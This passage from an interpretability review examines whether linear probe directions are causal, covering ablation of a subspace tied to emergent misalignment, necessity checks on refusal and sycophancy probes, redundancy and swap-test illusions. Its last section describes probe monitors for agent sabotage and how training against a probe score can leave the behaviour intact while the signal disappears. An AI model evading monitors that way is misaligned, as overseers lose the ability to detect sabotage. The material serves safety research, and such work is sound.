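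It is less clear what the subspace represents. Under the projection, the model also failed to learn the narrow harmful behaviour in its training data, and its score for that behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0. The projection may have blocked misalignment itself, or it may have left the model unable to portray any reckless character, which would prevent misalignment as a side effect.

Nadaf tried to separate these possibilities in another test by taking a component for the misaligned disposition, removing whatever it shared with a component for the ability to depict a bad author, and ablating the rest. If the disposition and the ability were separable, misalignment should have fallen much more than the ability to depict bad authors, but that ability fell slightly more. The standardised difference was −0.23, with an interval that included zero. The test had limited statistical power, so it doesn't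 establish that the two are inseparable. The experiments are good evidence that a subspace related to character affects misalignment in this model, but they don't justify calling it a misalignment variable.

### Accurate probes that fail the necessity check

In 2026, an independent researcher proposed a necessity check for safety probes. A direction should detect and steer a behaviour, and projecting the direction out should also suppress that behaviour. The researcher tested this on refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in four model families, using both logistic regression and the difference of class means.

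Most of the probes had AUROCs of at least 0.91, and stronger steering had proportionally larger effects. Projecting out the directions was much less reliable. On Gemma-2, removing the difference of means for refusal increased refusals by 3 percentage points, whereas removing the logistic regression direction suppressed them. For sycophancy in Llama-3, only removing the difference of means worked. In either case, a researcher who tried only one kind of probe could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

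The suggested explanation is a confounder. If refused prompts tend to be more formal, the difference of means combines a direction for refusal with one for formality, and projecting out the combination may leave most of the refusal signal in place. On Gemma-2, removing the main direction of variation within the classes before fitting the probe changed the effect of projection from a 3-point increase to a 17-point decrease.

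The researcher then proposed choosing between the two versions of the difference of means by their cosine similarity. The rule selected a direction that suppressed the behaviour in 17 of 22 cases and flagged the other five. The researcher set its threshold using those same cases, so the rule needs testing on other behaviours.

Even a direction that affects behaviour may contain parts that don't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to break a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into features. They ranked the features twice, once by how closely each aligned with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to it. The two rankings shared only about 12% of their top features.

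The researchers made both rankings using half of the statements and tested the effect of removing features on the other half. Removing the shared features changed 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for features that only the probe ranked highly and 1.0% for random features. This is a smaller contrast than the paper's headline figures of up to 27%, 6% and 1%. The comparison also favored the shared features, because the researchers had chosen them partly for their influence on the answer.

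In a test on 800 statements, removing shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and four from "False" to "True". The changed answers were all still valid, but they weren't more honest. The features clearly affect the output, but they may push the model towards "True" in general rather than represent its judgement of each statement.

### When removing the direction changes nothing

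A failed necessity check doesn't prove that the model ignores the concept. Suppose an activation stores the same label $y$ twice, as $h=(y,y)$, and the probe uses only the first copy. Projecting out the first coordinate leaves $(0,y)$. The old probe now fails, but a new one can read $y$ perfectly from the second copy. If the rest of the model also uses only the second copy, its behaviour won't change.

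*Refit the Probe* uses this example to explain results on small models trained to track brackets or determine whether a string has an odd or even number of ones. After projecting out a probe's direction, the study trained a new probe at the same layer, which recovered the original accuracy in every case tested. On the odd-or-even task, removing one direction from a pretrained Mamba model (an alternative to the transformer) reduced its accuracy by only 0.02%. That null result was misleading, because removing directions until no linear probe worked destroyed nearly all of the model's accuracy.

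A large drop in accuracy is ambiguous for the same reason. On the bracket task, projecting out the direction reduced a transformer's accuracy by almost a third, but a new probe could still read the answer perfectly. The model depended on the copy of the information that the projection removed, but the projection had not removed all of the information. Training another probe after the intervention takes little compute and shows whether the removal worked.

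Later layers can also restore what an earlier intervention removed. When Elazar and colleagues used INLP to remove the coarse part of speech from any of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than without the removal. Later layers can recover the information because INLP removes only what a linear classifier can use, and those layers are nonlinear.

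Researchers therefore need a positive control, an intervention of the same kind that ought to work. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) first tried to steer a model towards a different answer at the point where it answers. This control changed none of 400 answers, so the paper called its steering results uninterpretable instead of reporting that the direction had no effect.

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) had a more successful control. It tested 25 prompts on which a language model gave a false answer although the true one was detectable inside it. Removing the direction for the false word restored the true answer in 11 cases, while removing a truth probe's direction at the same layers and positions restored it in none. Redundancy could still explain the probe result, but the control shows that removing a direction from those layers can change the model's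 answer.

### When swapping creates an effect

Swapping values along a direction can produce exactly the expected change in output even if the network doesn't normally use that direction. Makelov and colleagues show this with a network that copies a number $x$ from its input to its output. It has three hidden numbers, $h=(x,0,x)$, and its output is $0\cdot h_1+2\cdot h_2+1\cdot h_3$. The first hidden number varies with $x$ but doesn't affect the output, the second would affect the output but is always 0, and the third passes $x$ to the output.

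A linear probe along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ can read $x$ perfectly, because the first number varies with $x$. Suppose we swap the coordinate along this direction from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. The hidden numbers become $(3,2,1)$ and the output is $2\cdot2+1=5$, as if the input had been 5. The swap used the variation in the first number to activate the dormant second one. The direction passes both the probe test and the swap test, even though the output normally depends on $x$ only through the third number.

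*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains where such effects come from. To a first approximation, swapping along a unit direction $u$ changes the output by $(g\cdot u)(u\cdot\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two activations and $g$ is the output's sensitivity to each coordinate. The effects along a full set of perpendicular directions add up to $g\cdot\Delta$, the effect of swapping the whole activation. In the small network, the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ contributes $+4$, $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt2$ contributes $-4$, and the third number contributes $+4$. Swapping the first two numbers together would not change the output, because the $+4$ and $-4$ from the first two directions cancel.

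Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 Small. If a sentence introduces Mary and John and then breaks off just as John is giving something to someone, the model correctly continues with "Mary". The researchers trained a direction in one MLP to encode the order of the names. Swapping it between sentences reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, but swapping the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened that preference. When they kept only the part of the direction that affects the MLP's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. A direction in the running total did much better, with a reduction of 140.7% that fell only to 127.5% in the same test. (Anything above 100% means that the model on average preferred the wrong name.)

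Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such effects as discoveries about how networks represent information. They also argue that a good direction can fail the test. In the small network, they calculate that the part of the third number's direction that affects the output accounts for only 20% of the effect. That figure depends on leaving this part shorter than a unit vector. When rescaled to unit length, it produces the full effect, but so does the corresponding part of the disputed direction, so the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network.

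Wu and colleagues raise a stronger objection to the GPT-2 result. The MLP direction changed the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases, so they conclude that the search failed to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to such a task, so one of them can matter without changing the prediction on its own.

It is useful to compare the effect of intervening on a direction with the effect of swapping the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that directions trained to maximise their effect often had a larger effect than the full swap. In one small Qwen model, a direction trained to change the answer about a film review had three times the effect of replacing the whole review. Training the direction to match the effect of the replacement instead removed most of the excess. An ordinary linear probe is less prone to this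 problem because its training doesn't use the model's output, but the problem returns if a researcher tries many probes and keeps the one that steers best.

### Monitoring without a causal direction

A probe used as a monitor only needs to predict the behaviour. Suppose a system prompt tells an agent to sabotage some code, and a probe detects that instruction in the activations. If the agent nearly always obeys, the probe will predict sabotage very well, even if the direction it reads has no effect on the agent's decision. Ravichander and colleagues also see probes as useful for finding what information is available, regardless of how it came to be encoded.

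Such a monitor is useful only while the signal predicts the behaviour. The probe will raise false alarms if further training teaches the agent to refuse instructions to sabotage code, and it will miss any sabotage the agent starts without being told to. A developer therefore has to retest the monitor on newly observed behaviour after each fine-tuning run and whenever the agent's inputs change.

Training a model to lower its probe score is particularly risky, because the model may lose the signal the probe reads but keep the behaviour. Choosing a direction that causally affects the behaviour only partly reduces this risk. Nadaf cites an earlier attempt to penalise a trait's direction during training, which failed because the model came to represent the trait along other directions.

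A developer who wants to change a behaviour, and not just detect it, needs a direction that causally affects it. *COMPASS* (2026) steered the attention heads where probes could best predict whether a model's answer was correct. This lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a set of maths problems from 40.8% to 23.6%.
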